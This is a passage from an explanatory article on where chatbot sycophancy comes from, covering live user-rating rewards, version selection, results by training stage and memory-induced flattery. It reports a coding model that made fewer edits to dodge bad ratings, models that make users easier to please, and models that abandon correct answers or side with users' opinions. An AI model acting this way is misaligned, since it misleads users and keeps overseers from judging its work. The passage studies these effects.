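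The model also learned to avoid bad ratings. Users could not penalise it for code it had not written, so it began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. The questions sounded helpful, but the model made fewer and fewer edits until the company noticed and changed the reward. The model could control which of its decisions people had a chance to judge, so it could avoid bad ratings without changing anyone's standards.

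Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because they are trying to get something done. This is plausible for code, which may visibly fail when somebody runs it. It is less convincing for a chatbot that gives personal advice, because the user may never find out that the advice was bad.

Choosing between versions of a system can reward influence even if no single training run does. Suppose a company repeatedly keeps the version with the highest user ratings. If some versions make their users easier to please, and the tests last long enough for this to affect ratings, the company will tend to keep those versions. Krueger and colleagues found the same effect in experiments with population-based training.

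None of these live tests measured whether users' standards had changed. A company could test this by randomly assigning willing users to versions trained with or without the live reward, then asking everyone to rate the same set of replies several months later. If the two groups rated the replies differently, the systems had changed users' standards.

### Flattery from other stages of training

The strongest recent challenge to blaming ratings comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested three open models, each with three to eight billion parameters, after every major stage of training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example replies. The model learns to favour replies that raters preferred only after these stages, in preference training. Two of the models went through a further stage with automatically checked rewards.

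Yang and colleagues used three tests: whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it sides with the user's stated opinion, and whether it protects the user's self-image in personal matters. The table shows the percentage of replies that were sycophantic, averaged over the three models.

| Test | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
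|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, so removing the reward for pleasing raters would probably leave most of it in these models. Designers would also have to change the example replies.

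This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' analysis, which predicts an increase only when the reward favours agreement. It also doesn't rule out user ratings as a cause of the GPT-4o update's sycophancy, because the three models learned from stored comparisons and not from product users' thumbs-up ratings. The study used language models as judges and had to exclude incoherent replies from some of the pretraining results. Other evidence on pretrained models conflicts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early finding of sycophancy in such models did not hold for OpenAI's models.

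The example replies may reflect earlier ratings. OpenAI says its fine-tuning uses ideal replies written by people or existing models. If an existing model learned from ratings to flatter, a new model could pick up the habit by imitating its replies, even if the new model's objective never rewarded pleasing anyone.

Sycophancy can also increase after training has finished. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 test messages from invented users. Placing a matching user profile just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed personal details also increased it, even when the details belonged to a different invented user. A long passage of unrelated analysis slightly reduced it. The models received no reward or training during these tests. A company could therefore remove every reward for pleasing users from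 training and still make its chatbot more sycophantic by letting it remember personal details about them.
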